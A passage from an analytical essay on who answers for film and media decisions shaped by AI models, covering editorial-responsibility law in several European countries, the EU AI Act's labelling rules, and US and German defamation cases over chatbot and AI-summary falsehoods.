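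How far this applies to film depends on what the studio has promised. Studios have no obligation to read unsolicited scripts, so a writer whose work scores badly has a weaker claim than someone seeking parole. A competition that takes an entry fee and advertises expert judges owes its entrants more. People whom a film portrays may also have a claim, even though they never submitted anything. If the hospital drama is based on a real nurse, the studio should at least consider what the new ending suggests about her, since the program was never designed to do so.

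Giubilini suggests in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that the debate about gaps in medicine reveals obligations that professionals have before anyone assesses the tool. The same approach works for the executive. If, before the studio bought the program, it was her job to think about what the ending meant, the purchase didn't remove that duty.

### Four executives and one ending

The defence depends on a model being special in some way, so it helps to compare the executive with three others who make the same change and end up with the same film. One decides by tossing a coin, another follows a reader whose taste she trusts, and the third responds to the results of a test screening.

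| Reason for the change | Who judged the ending? | What she can tell the patients' group |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Nobody | She could not choose between the two |
| Reader's advice | The reader | The reader's reasons, and he can take further questions |
| Test screening | The viewers | How many disliked the first version, and what they wrote |
| Model's score | Nobody | Which version scored higher, and what the score predicts |

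The coin toss causes the most trouble for the third premise. She couldn't control how the coin landed and could never explain why it came up heads. If responsibility required control and understanding of the process, she would be less answerable than anyone. Yet most people would hold her entirely responsible and would ask why she tossed a coin. She might have a decent reply, perhaps that the director and the writer had argued for weeks and she thought both endings equally good. But she would have to give it herself, because nobody would accept that the coin had decided.

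The reader is opaque too, since neither he nor anyone else can describe what happened in his brain when he disliked the nurse's defeat. The reasons he gives may be partly invented afterwards, as people's reasons often are. But he has read the script, he can respond to an objection, and he may change his mind. If his advice was careless, he can lose his job over it. Relying on him adds a second person who can answer for the decision, whereas relying on the model does so only if the vendor agrees to explain itself.

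Studios changed endings because of test screenings long before scoring programs existed. In the original ending of *Fatal Attraction* (1987), Glenn Close's character killed herself and left the man who had rejected her under suspicion of murder. Preview audiences disliked it, so Paramount paid for a new one in which the man's wife shoots her. Close objected to the change. Critics have argued for decades about what the new ending implies about single women, and they direct their complaints at the people who made the film. Nobody expects the preview audience to answer for it, since those viewers reported their reactions and had no say in what the studio did about them.

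A model's score and the preview both estimate how audiences will respond. But the preview audience had watched the film, and the studio could ask them what they disliked, whereas the score extrapolates from other films. That makes the score weaker evidence in one respect, although a model trained on thousands of releases might still predict takings better than one roomful of people. The executive cannot tell from either one whether the ending is fair to patients.

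All four executives are therefore accountable for the change, but they differ in how well they can justify it. The one who used the coin admits that she had no reason to prefer this ending. The one who used the score probably thinks she had a reason, but she has only a prediction about money or viewing.

The model does differ in one way, because a single program can influence many films at once. If 100 executives each toss a coin to choose between a bleak ending and a hopeful one, about 50 films will end bleakly. If they all use the same program and it favours hopeful endings, there may be hardly any bleak ones. Each executive can answer for her own film, but none of them decided that films about institutions should nearly always end with a confession. Test screenings push in the same direction, since audiences often prefer happy endings, but each film gets a different audience, which can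 surprise the studio. Whoever chose the program's target comes closest to being able to answer for the overall pattern, and that person may work for a vendor the public has never heard of.

### If films never had a single speaker

Someone might reply that nothing has been lost, because a film was never one person's statement. Hundreds of people work on it. An actor may improvise a line that stays in the film, rain may force the crew to drop a scene, and a studio note may come from senior executives without a name attached. The Sony emails show how hard it already was to say who decided to make *Pixels*. On this view, a model is one more influence in a process that nobody ever fully controlled or understood.

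This is a good description of how films are made, and it should discourage anyone from imagining a past in which someone was responsible for every choice. But it leaves out that people could account for the earlier influences. The actor can explain the improvised line, and an editor can explain why the film still works without the scene that the rain spoiled. A note from management came from a person, even if the writer never learned who it was. When a program generates the note, there may be no such person. And unlike the weather, which people have also always blamed, a report that gives the writer's ending 63 out of 100 looks very much like an opinion.

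The reply does little to support the black-box defence in any case. If critics could reasonably ask the studio why the ending of *Fatal Attraction* changed, even though hundreds of people made the film, then someone can owe an explanation for a film that has no single speaker. An executive who uses a model when ordering a new ending is still the person who ordered it, and she has one more influence to describe.

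## Editorial responsibility attached to a named person or company

The patients' group would have an easier time if the law had specified in advance who is responsible for the film. Press law did this for newspapers long before AI models existed, and some countries have extended the idea to broadcasting and film. Editorial responsibility, as lawyers call it, attaches to a role or a company regardless of who or what produced the content, so a court doesn't have to find out who wrote a sentence or chose a scene.

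Rules that hold a named person or company responsible for editorial decisions avoid the problem of many hands, and they should also rule out the black-box defence. In practice they work only for the content each law covers, and many laws don't cover films.

### Sweden's responsible editor

In Sweden, *The Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression* (1991) is part of the constitution and covers films as well as radio and television. A film counts as a "technical recording" because people need a device to watch it. The law applies once someone has shown, sold or otherwise released the film to the public in Sweden.

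Whoever had the film made must appoint a responsible editor, who has to be a human being living in Sweden and can't be a minor or bankrupt. Every copy must carry her name. She has the power to decide what the film contains, and any agreement that restricts this power is void. She is liable for offences in the film, such as defamation or agitation against a population group. The law treats her as having known the film's contents and allowed its release, so she can't escape liability by showing that she never watched it or that a model generated the scene. The victim can claim damages from both her and the company that had the film made.

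If the company appointed no qualified editor, or appointed one "for appearance's sake", the company itself is liable. If that company is based abroad, whoever distributes the film in Sweden is liable instead. For example, if an American studio film had no Swedish editor, its Swedish distributor would be liable despite having had no part in making it.

Sweden also lets the people who worked on a film stay anonymous, and a court deciding who is liable generally may not ask who the writer was. This protects sources and whistleblowers, but it can also leave people without an explanation. If the hospital drama defamed a real nurse, she could hold the responsible editor liable and win damages without ever learning why the scene was there. The patients' group would get neither damages nor an explanation, because it isn't an offence to portray hospitals as kinder than they are.

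Sweden has a separate law for print, the *Freedom of the Press Act*, under which a writer, an editor or a publisher may be responsible. For a book, the writer is normally the first to be held responsible. If a model wrote the book, a court would have to treat the person who prompted the model as the writer, or hold the editor or publisher responsible instead.

The Swedish system suits streaming less well than cinema. When a viewer orders a film from an online library, the law applies only if nobody but the operator can change what the library contains. The operator must also be, for example, a news organisation or a professional producer, or hold a special certificate. The first condition suits a recording that is the same for everyone, but a service that let subscribers order a new ending from a model would have trouble meeting it, because each subscriber's request would help decide what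 they saw.

### Norway's defence for careful editors

Norway's Media Liability Act, which took effect in July 2020, requires the owner of a news outlet to appoint an editor and the outlet to publish the editor's name (Medietilsynet's English translation, *Act relating to the editorial independence and liability of editor-controlled journalistic media*, 2020). As in Sweden, the editor must be a human being. The editor can be fined or imprisoned for up to six months for content that would have made them guilty of an offence if they had known about it, and owes compensation on the same basis.

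But unlike a Swedish editor, she can avoid liability by showing that she was not to blame for any lack of control over the content or for how she ran the newsroom.

Suppose a news site uses a model to write 300 match reports every weekend, and one of them falsely claims that a coach took a bribe. Under the Swedish rule, the responsible editor would answer for the report as though she had read it. A Norwegian editor would have to explain what checks she had made. She could mention that the model had never made such an error, but she would also have to explain why she published 300 reports that nobody had read. Her case would be stronger if she had told staff to read every report that accused someone of misconduct and a normally reliable employee had missed this one.

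The act exempts people whose only contribution was technical, such as those who print or transmit the material. The exemption presumably covers an engineer who keeps the website running. It fits the supplier of the model less well, because the supplier's program generated the accusation, but the act doesn't address that situation directly.

Norwegian editors also have unusual protection from their employers. Owners and managers may not instruct or overrule them on editorial matters. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, owners may not even demand to preview material. An owner who ordered the newsroom to rank its front page by clicks would probably break the rule against editorial instructions, because the order would decide which stories were most prominent. By contrast, a film studio head who told a development executive to follow a model's scores would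 be giving an ordinary management instruction.

The Norwegian Ministry of Culture's *Public consultation on a proposal for a new Media Liability Act* (2018) describes the proposed act as technology neutral, so it makes no difference whether a person or a program wrote the text. But the act applies only to outlets that regularly produce journalism, so it doesn't cover a studio that makes a hospital drama.

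### France and the fixed message

France's 1982 law on audiovisual communication sets the order in which people answer for offences such as defamation on air or online, starting with the publication director. Every service must have one, and in a company the post goes automatically to the legal representative, usually the chief executive or chair.

The director is the principal offender only if the service fixed the message, normally by recording or storing it, before communicating it to the public. Otherwise prosecutors charge the author or, failing an author, the producer. If they charge the director, they can also charge the author as an accomplice.

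The condition makes sense for live broadcasting. A director can have someone check a recorded interview, but she can't stop a guest from slandering somebody on live television. Sweden makes a similar allowance, since its constitution permits a rule that people in live programmes answer for their own words. Content that software produces for each viewer is harder to classify:

| What the viewer receives | Did the service fix it beforehand? | Who would answer in France? |
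|---|---|---|
| The same recap as everyone else | Yes | The publication director |
| One of 20 stored posters, which a model picked | The poster, yes; the choice of viewer, no | Probably the publication director |
| A recap that a model writes when the viewer asks for it | Arguable | The director, or else an author or producer |

Amazon's *Fallout* recap was a finished video that the service could have checked. If a recap like that defamed someone, the director would answer for it, whether or not she had watched it. She would also answer for a defamatory poster, because it defames the person in it no matter how the service decided who would see it.

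A recap written on request is the difficult case. The service does literally fix it before sending it, because a computer has to store each sentence, however briefly. But if the purpose of the condition is to give someone the chance to check, half a second on a server is too short. A court that took this view would excuse the director and look for an author. It couldn't convict a model, and the engineers who built the model didn't choose the words.

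That would leave the producer, which French courts, in cases about online forums, have taken to mean the person who took the initiative in setting up the service. But in 2011 France's Constitutional Council ruled that people who run forums can't be liable as producers solely because of a user's message that they didn't know about before it appeared. A streaming service might claim the same protection for a recap that nobody there had read, and if a court accepted the claim, there would be no one left to prosecute. The comparison is weak, though, because the recap would come from the service's own program rather than from a stranger.

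### Who controls a catalogue

Under the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the company with editorial responsibility for a television channel or streaming service is its provider and must follow the rules on matters such as advertising and the protection of children. The directive defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection of programmes and over their organisation, in a schedule for television or a catalogue for an on-demand service. Whether the company is also legally liable for the content depends on national law.

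Netflix selects its programmes in the ordinary sense, because people there license or commission them. But a model determines much of what each member sees first, so it is less obvious who controls how the catalogue is organised.

Under the directive's definition, the company that runs a video-sharing platform, such as YouTube, determines how the videos are organised, "including by automatic means or algorithms", but lacks editorial responsibility for them. Automated ranking therefore still counts as the company's own organisation. The company lacks editorial responsibility because users supply the videos. A streaming service that chooses its titles and ranks them with a model seems to control both selection and organisation.

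Netflix probably does control its catalogue as a whole, because it could change the titles, the images or the program's aims at any time. One could object that calling this control "effective" stretches the word, since nobody at Netflix chose the image Stacia Brown saw for *Like Father* or could have told her in advance which one it would be.

Programmes that a model makes on request would test the definition further. The directive treats a programme as an item in a schedule or catalogue that the provider has established. If a viewer asks a model for an episode in which the nurse wins her case, the episode it makes was never in the catalogue for anyone to select.

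In Britain, the provider of a television channel must hold a licence and follow the Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, the media regulator. The Communications Act 2003 defines the provider as the company with general control over which programmes the channel contains, even if it doesn't control what is in each one. A channel that buys a finished drama from an independent producer is still responsible to Ofcom for it, and would be even if the producer had followed a model's advice on the ending. Under the code, dramas based on real events should not treat people or organisations unfairly. A nurse who recognised herself in the hospital drama could therefore complain after a television broadcast, but the code doesn't cover cinemas.

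A company can't keep a UK broadcasting licence if someone else makes the editorial decisions. In 2021 Ofcom withdrew the licence of CGTN, a Chinese news channel, because the company that held it distributed the channel but had no editorial responsibility for its programmes. A broadcaster that let an outside supplier's model fill its whole schedule might have to explain how its role differed from that company's. It could answer that it had chosen the model and could overrule it, and this would be more convincing if it had sometimes done so.

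### Text that needs no AI label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A company can leave off the label if people have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

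The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) place the transparency duty on the deployer, the person or body that uses an AI system under its authority. In a newsroom this is the company, and its journalists don't count as separate deployers. A deployer doesn't need technical control over the system, as long as it decides how to use it and for what purpose. A publisher can therefore have the duty even if nobody there understands the model.

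Matters of public interest include politics, health, consumer safety and cultural developments that people may want to debate. A newspaper's AI summary of its own article on a town council decision qualifies, but an AI-generated fantasy novel and most product descriptions don't. A streaming service will therefore rarely need to label an AI-written synopsis.

The text must also be available to a fairly large number of unrelated readers. The European Commission's guidelines exclude a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. A newspaper that publishes one AI summary for 10,000 readers must therefore label or review it. This rule may not require either step if the newspaper lets those readers each ask a chatbot for a summary, even though an editor would find errors far harder to catch. A separate rule requires chatbots to be identified as AI unless this is obvious.

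The European Commission approved the guidelines on 20 July 2026 but left formal adoption until the translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but regulators will probably rely on the guidelines. A company that breaks the labelling rules can be fined up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

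### What counts as a review

The European Commission's guidelines require human review by someone with relevant knowledge, who must examine the substance of the text and check its facts. Editorial control requires a responsible editor, or a similar body, with the authority to approve, change or reject the text because of its content. Spell-checking, quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content, and a check by another AI system meet neither standard.

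The exception ends if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. Suppose an editor checks an AI-written report that a council "failed to inspect" a care home for two years. A second program then shortens it for the newspaper's app and writes that the council "closed its eyes to abuse". The app version needs a label or another human review. A program that tests new headlines on readers could cause the same problem.

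The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Under Commitment 4 of its section for deployers, a signatory must record the name, role and contact details of the person or company with editorial responsibility. The signatory must also describe its review procedures and the staff assigned to them. The contact details must be public, but they can be for a position or company rather than an individual. Signatories don't have to keep a record of each review. Media companies that already follow editorial standards under media law or self-regulation can use their existing procedures.

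The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the code as adequate. Companies that sign it can expect fewer questions from regulators about how they comply.

The lack of individual records is understandable, since newspapers publish a great deal and have good reason to keep regulators away from their drafts and sources. But it makes the rule hard to enforce. Under the European Commission's guidelines, having an editorial policy isn't enough to prove review, yet a policy and a list of staff may be all that a signatory has to show. If someone complains about an article, the company can say that an editor read it, and there may be no document to prove otherwise.

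A regulator can use the description of staffing to judge whether editors have time to check each article, without seeing any drafts. If a website publishes 400 AI-written articles a day and has three editors who each work eight hours, the editors have at most 3.6 minutes for each article, which is too little time to check the facts in most news stories.

Media companies have another reason to claim that they review AI text, because the European Media Freedom Act can give them special protection when large online platforms want to restrict their content. *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says that to get this protection they must first declare that they don't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A company that makes this claim loosely therefore gains a commercial advantage as well as avoiding a label.

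When the exception works properly, readers get an editor who has checked the text and a company that answers for it, but they may not be told that AI wrote it. This seems a reasonable exchange if the review is real, but without a real review readers have neither a careful editor nor a warning.

A company that holds editorial responsibility can usually afford to pay compensation and can change the system that caused an error, which an individual editor often can't. But this arrangement has a similar drawback, because when the patients' group asks who decided something, it may be given a legal department's address instead of a person's name. The European Commission's guidelines require the responsible party to be easy to find, and they allow the company to put the details in its terms and conditions.

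### Films need a label but no editor

The exception for reviewed content covers only text, so a company that makes a deepfake has to disclose it even if an editor has approved it. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic.

This duty is lighter for films. If a work is evidently artistic or fictional, the company can disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission's code allows a notice in the credits or, in a cinema, on the ticket. A film needs such a notice if it makes an actor digitally younger or recreates a dead one, but generally not if it puts real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie. A documentary may need the ordinary label, because its informative purpose outweighs its creative one.

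A notice discloses only that AI was involved. If the altered version of *Together* opened in Europe today, the audience might learn from a notice that AI had modified the film, but the notice wouldn't have to disclose that the bride was originally a groom or who ordered the change.

The duty to disclose a deepfake can also fall on a company the audience has never heard of. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a broadcaster or platform that only shows somebody else's finished work isn't a deployer. Neither is a company that commissions an advert but leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. A studio that left those decisions to an effects company could presumably make the same argument. The effects company would then have to disclose the deepfake, though it might have no control over the credits unless its contract gave it some.

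The more serious limit is that Article 50(4) applies only to content that AI has generated or altered. A newspaper that lets a model write three sentences about a council therefore has more obligations under the article than a studio that lets a model choose all its films. In the hospital drama, a person wrote the gentler ending and actors performed it. The model only scored it higher than the writer's version, so nobody has to label the film or accept editorial responsibility for the change. The article also doesn't cover a filter that rejects 950 scripts unread or a program that ranks the care home story below the divorce story.

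### An editor who couldn't have read it

Responsible-editor laws can produce what Elish called a moral crumple zone, in which a named editor takes the blame for something she never saw. This risk predates algorithms, since no editor reads every word of a daily newspaper. But a newspaper editor can read some of it, knows the staff and can judge which articles are likely to cause trouble. An editor responsible for a program that writes a separate text for every reader may not be able to do any of these things.

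Sweden has the best safeguard against using a junior employee in this way. The coordinator with ten minutes to approve a dozen recaps couldn't properly serve as responsible editor, because she can't decide their content or delay their release. If a company appointed her anyway, the company would be liable, because Swedish law doesn't let it pass liability to an editor who is manifestly incapable of using her powers.

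It's harder to say what would happen to a senior editor who has full legal power over a service that produces 10,000 texts an hour. She can't read them all, but she can switch the program off, limit it to safer subjects or insist on tests before it runs. It seems fair to hold her responsible for those choices. If the Swedish rule applied to the service, she would be convicted as though she had personally approved one false sentence among thousands, which is harsher.

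Norwegian law would be more lenient toward the editor, who could escape liability by showing that she had done everything that could reasonably be expected of her. But under the act, the owner is liable when someone working for it is liable. If the editor had taken proper care and nobody else on the staff was at fault, the person the program falsely accused might be unable to claim compensation from the owner under that provision.

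## Fault in court when no person chose the words

In the United States, as in Norway, someone falsely accused by a program could go without compensation if the staff had taken care. American courts generally award damages for defamation only if somebody was at fault, and they require more serious fault when the victim is well known.

Suppose a streaming service offers an AI-written recap of a hospital drama, and the recap wrongly claims that a real nurse falsified a patient's records. If she sued, the court would have to decide whose statement this was and whether anyone was at fault for publishing it. Companies have had little success arguing that their software's words belong to somebody else. They have had more success arguing that they weren't at fault, because the usual tests depend on what a person knew or should have known, and it's possible that nobody saw the words.

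### Whose statement it is

In 2024, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. According to its answer, he could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket. Another page on the same site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

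Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

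German courts have reached similar conclusions about defamation. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, to stop claiming that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a campaign group. Grok had posted the claim on X, and the court treated the post as xAI's own because xAI was responsible for the account. This was an interim order, which German courts can issue without a full trial.

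On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results (PPC Land, *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*). People who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond along with the word "scam" got a summary saying that the company was known for dubious practices. The program had confused the publishers with other companies (*Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*). According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court saw the summary as an independent answer because it combined material from several websites in a way that none of them had.

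Google replied that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor, writing for Deutsche Welle, reports that the judges rejected this argument because nothing in the summary suggested it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal.

Both German orders were easier to obtain than damages would have been, because a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault to have a German court stop a false statement, but generally does to get compensation.

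A studio would have even more trouble disowning a line in a finished film, because it chose to release the film under its own name. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a survey of the American cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, warns that anyone who republishes an AI-generated falsehood may face a claim. The model's supplier might escape liability, leaving the studio as the only defendant.

### What an American plaintiff must prove

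According to Quinn Emanuel, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about her to at least one other person, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement harmed her reputation. The nurse could sue over the recap, but the patients' group couldn't sue over the gentler ending, because a confession by an invented hospital executive isn't a statement about any of its members.

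How much fault a defamation plaintiff must prove depends on who she is. A private person generally has to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public official or public figure has to show actual malice, which the U.S. Supreme Court defined in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Spite is not part of the test. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a publisher is reckless if it publishes despite serious doubts about the statement's truth, but failing to check isn't enough on its own. The plaintiff must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not".

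*Sullivan* also settled whose knowledge counts when a newspaper is sued for libel. In 1960 the New York Times ran a full-page advertisement raising money for the civil rights movement. The advertisement contained several mistakes about how the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesters. An Alabama jury awarded $500,000 for libel to L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police. News stories in the paper's files contradicted the advertisement, but nobody had checked it against them. The manager who accepted it had relied on the reputations of the people who appeared to endorse it.

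The Supreme Court overturned the award. The stories in the newspaper's files didn't prove that it "knew" the advertisement was false, because the plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for publishing the advertisement knew. At most, they had been negligent.

This protects a newspaper from answering for every fact that somebody in the building once knew. It also means that a company can have the correct information and still lack actual malice. If the streaming service's model had been trained on a news report that cleared the nurse, that report would be much like the stories in the Times's files. If no employee read the recap, the nurse would have to find someone else whose state of mind counts, perhaps the manager who launched the program or the staff who handle complaints. If she were famous enough to be a public figure and the court decided that none of them had the necessary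 knowledge or doubts, she would lose her case, however badly the recap had damaged her.

### Who made Fairstein the villain

Lawyers can often trace a scene in a drama about real people back to a decision. Linda Fairstein ran the Manhattan district attorney's sex crimes unit in 1989, when police arrested five Black and Latino youths over the rape of a jogger in Central Park. Courts convicted all five, then cleared them after another man confessed. Netflix's 2019 miniseries *When They See Us* portrays Fairstein by name as the main villain, and she sued Netflix, the director Ava DuVernay and the writer Attica Locke.

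Fairstein objected to 12 scenes, and the court dismissed seven of them as not defamatory, according to Simple Justice's *DuVernay and Netflix Lose Summary Judgment Against Fairstein* (2023). In *Fairstein v. Netflix*, Judge Castel (2021) let her sue over the other five. She alleged, among other things, that the series showed her withholding evidence, coercing confessions and directing a racially discriminatory police round-up. In the judge's view, an average viewer could think these scenes had "a basis in fact", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Netflix Must Face Defamation Lawsuit by Prosecutor Over Central Park Five Case* (2021).

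In 2023 the defendants asked Castel to end the case for lack of evidence of actual malice, and he refused. His ruling, excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, compared the series with the documents behind it. The writers' research included plenty of criticism of the police and prosecutors, but it did not describe Fairstein doing these things, and some of it named other people who had. In creative notes, writers and Netflix employees also suggested heightening her worst qualities for dramatic effect. According to Zirin (2023), a former federal prosecutor, Locke admitted under questioning that a scene about a surprise DNA test was "invented".

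Invention alone was not enough to prove malice. Lowe Law notes that Castel accepted made-up dialogue and condensed timelines as ordinary tools of drama. Legal Newsline's *When they sue us* quotes a passage in which he was troubled by evidence that the defendants had "reverse-engineered plot points" to give Fairstein actions and opinions that weren't hers.

Netflix had hoped to present itself as a distributor that relied on experienced producers and writers, according to an article on the website of the law firm Nesenoff & Miltenberg (2023). Notes from its own staff made that position harder to defend. The parties settled in June 2024, shortly before the trial, so no jury ruled on it. Fairstein received no money, but Netflix agreed to give $1m to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and to move a disclaimer to the start of each episode.

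### Who wanted a "true story"

The series *Baby Reindeer*, released in April 2024, is about a struggling comedian and Martha, the woman who stalks him. Its creator, Richard Gadd, plays the comedian and based the story on his own experience. The first episode opens with the words "This is a true story". Later in the series, Martha pleads guilty and goes to prison. Viewers soon identified Martha as Fiona Harvey, a Scottish lawyer, although the series never names Harvey. Harvey denies stalking Gadd, and no court has convicted her of it.

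The five opening words are central to her case against Netflix because they present a dark comedy to viewers as fact. A disclaimer at the end of each episode acknowledged that the makers had fictionalised events, but Judge R. Gary Klausner gave the opening card more weight, according to MLRC's *Defamation Lawsuit against Baby Reindeer Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

The Irish Times' *Baby Reindeer was wrongly billed by Netflix as a true story* (2024) cites a Sunday Times report that Gadd had reservations about the card's "true story" line and that Netflix asked for it. Nukta's *Netflix loses bid to toss Baby Reindeer defamation lawsuit* notes that he reportedly preferred "based on a true story". In September 2024, Klausner ruled that if Netflix had insisted on the line despite those reservations, this suggested reckless disregard for the truth. He let the defamation claim proceed but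 dismissed Harvey's claims for negligence.

That ruling relied on a newspaper report that cited unnamed industry sources, and it came before Harvey had to prove anything. To win, she will probably need emails or testimony from the people who discussed the card.

Netflix appealed, which delayed the case for over a year until the appeals court decided that it lacked jurisdiction. In November 2026, Harvey filed a longer complaint seeking more than $150m, according to *‘Baby Reindeer’ Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint* (Patton, 2026). *Netflix Faces Revamped 'Baby Reindeer' Defamation Suit* (Weld, 2026) reports that she also wants the court to revive some of the dismissed claims. Her lawyer says the trial will begin on 18 May 2027 (*Un juez abre juicio contra Netflix por denuncia de la mujer*, Diario Libre, 2026).

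### If a model had suggested the scene

Suppose writers on a similar series had asked a language model to make a prosecutor more threatening, and it had produced the scene with the DNA test. A plaintiff would in some ways have better evidence because, as Quinn Emanuel points out, people who use these programs leave a record of their prompts, the output and what they did with it. A prompt that read "make her worse than she was" would be more damaging than most script notes.

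A writer might testify that she assumed the scene came from the research. This may be true, but the Supreme Court has been sceptical of similar claims. It explained in *St. Amant* that a publisher who relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call couldn't expect to win simply by saying it believed the caller. A writer who relied on a scene from a model that cited no source is in much the same position. Her claim would be easier to accept if the model had attached a convincing but invented source.

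A score would leave less evidence. If executives chose the harsher version of the prosecutor because it scored 71 and the other scored 63, the file might contain no note about heightening her worst qualities. But the plaintiff wouldn't need one. Actual malice concerns whether the people responsible believed the scene was true, and their reason for including it is only indirect evidence of that. An executive who knew that the real prosecutor never hid a DNA test would have actual malice even if no one could explain the score, so the black-box defence fails here.

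A program could also have chosen the wording on the *Baby Reindeer* card. Netflix already lets a program choose among posters that its staff have approved. If a similar program had tested "This is a true story" against "Based on a true story" and kept whichever held more viewers, no employee would have insisted on the stronger wording. But someone would have approved it as an option, and Harvey's lawyers could ask what that person knew about the script.

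Fault becomes difficult to establish when nobody reads the words before they reach the audience. Those who could read them also have an incentive not to, because an executive who reads a scene, has doubts and releases it anyway may have acted with actual malice, while one who defers to the model and never looks may have no doubts at all. The Supreme Court limited this advantage in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), holding that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as actual malice, though ordinary lack of interest does not.

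### Chatbots in American courts

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, won the first important American decision about a chatbot's false statement. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, and the court ruled against him in May 2025, before trial.

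OpenAI won on several grounds, as Quinn Emanuel describes. The court held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the output as fact. The output had included a warning that ChatGPT couldn't open the document, the journalist knew that ChatGPT's answers were sometimes fabricated, and he had the real complaint for comparison. He worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters also hadn't shown negligence or actual malice, because releasing software that can generate false statements isn't enough to establish either, and OpenAI had presented evidence of its efforts to reduce such errors. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

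The ruling about the reader would help a streaming service less, because the people who need a recap are the least likely to notice a mistake in it, as with the *Fallout* recap. They also don't have the nurse's employment records to check it against. A notice that the recap may contain errors would strengthen the service's case, though *Baby Reindeer* shows that its placement may matter to a court.

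Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim than Walters that people read the false statement and that it caused damage. Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers then mentioned what they had found on Google. The company sued in March 2025 and claims at least $110m. A federal court returned the case to Minnesota's courts in January 2026, and it was still pre-trial when Quinn Emanuel wrote its survey.

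Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has tested whether warning a company makes it responsible for what its model generates next. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely said he was at the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. Two months later he sued Google over 22 statements, including invented sexual assault accusations and an invented criminal record. The 22 statements began on 14 August, after he had sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August.

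The dates matter because courts normally judge fault at the moment of publication. A complaint about a film usually comes after its release, too late to prove what the makers knew at the time. But a chatbot produces a new statement each time someone asks, so a letter about one false answer can be evidence of what the company knew before the chatbot gave the next one.

Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google* on 24 July 2026. She confirmed that Starbuck must eventually prove malice in the individuals responsible for the statements, and that malice in "the organization itself" would not be enough. She also noted that little case law applies this rule to AI. Google argued that letters to its lawyers proved nothing about its engineers. Adams replied that the people responsible for policing the output might include the legal department, particularly since running such a system is "certainly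 a team effort".

If other courts follow her, someone could be held responsible for a false statement they were supposed to stop, even if they never wrote or read it. That would give the nurse a reason to write to the streaming service as soon as she saw the recap, and the service a reason to make sure somebody read her letter.

The rest of the ruling helps Starbuck less than it might seem, because Adams asked only whether he could conceivably win. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes Delaware's rules for this stage as unusually permissive. Adams even declined to disregard statements by Google's AI as evidence against the company. According to Starbuck, the AI had "admitted" to a deliberate bias against him and to giving falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. A jury should treat such admissions with great caution, given how badly Claude 3.5 Haiku described its own arithmetic.

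PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reported in October 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal, that no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. The *Starbuck* ruling didn't change that, since it only allowed the case to continue.

### Other ways to assign fault

The actual malice standard is poorly suited to statements that nobody saw, which is a reason to compare what the nurse would have to prove under other rules.

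| Rule | What the nurse must prove | If no employee saw the recap |
|---|---|---|
| Actual malice | A responsible person knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it | She probably loses, unless someone had warned the staff |
| Negligence | The service failed to take reasonable care | It depends on how the service tested and monitored the program |
| Combined knowledge | The staff knew enough between them | She wins if the pieces add up |
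| Strict liability | The service published a false and damaging claim about her | She wins |

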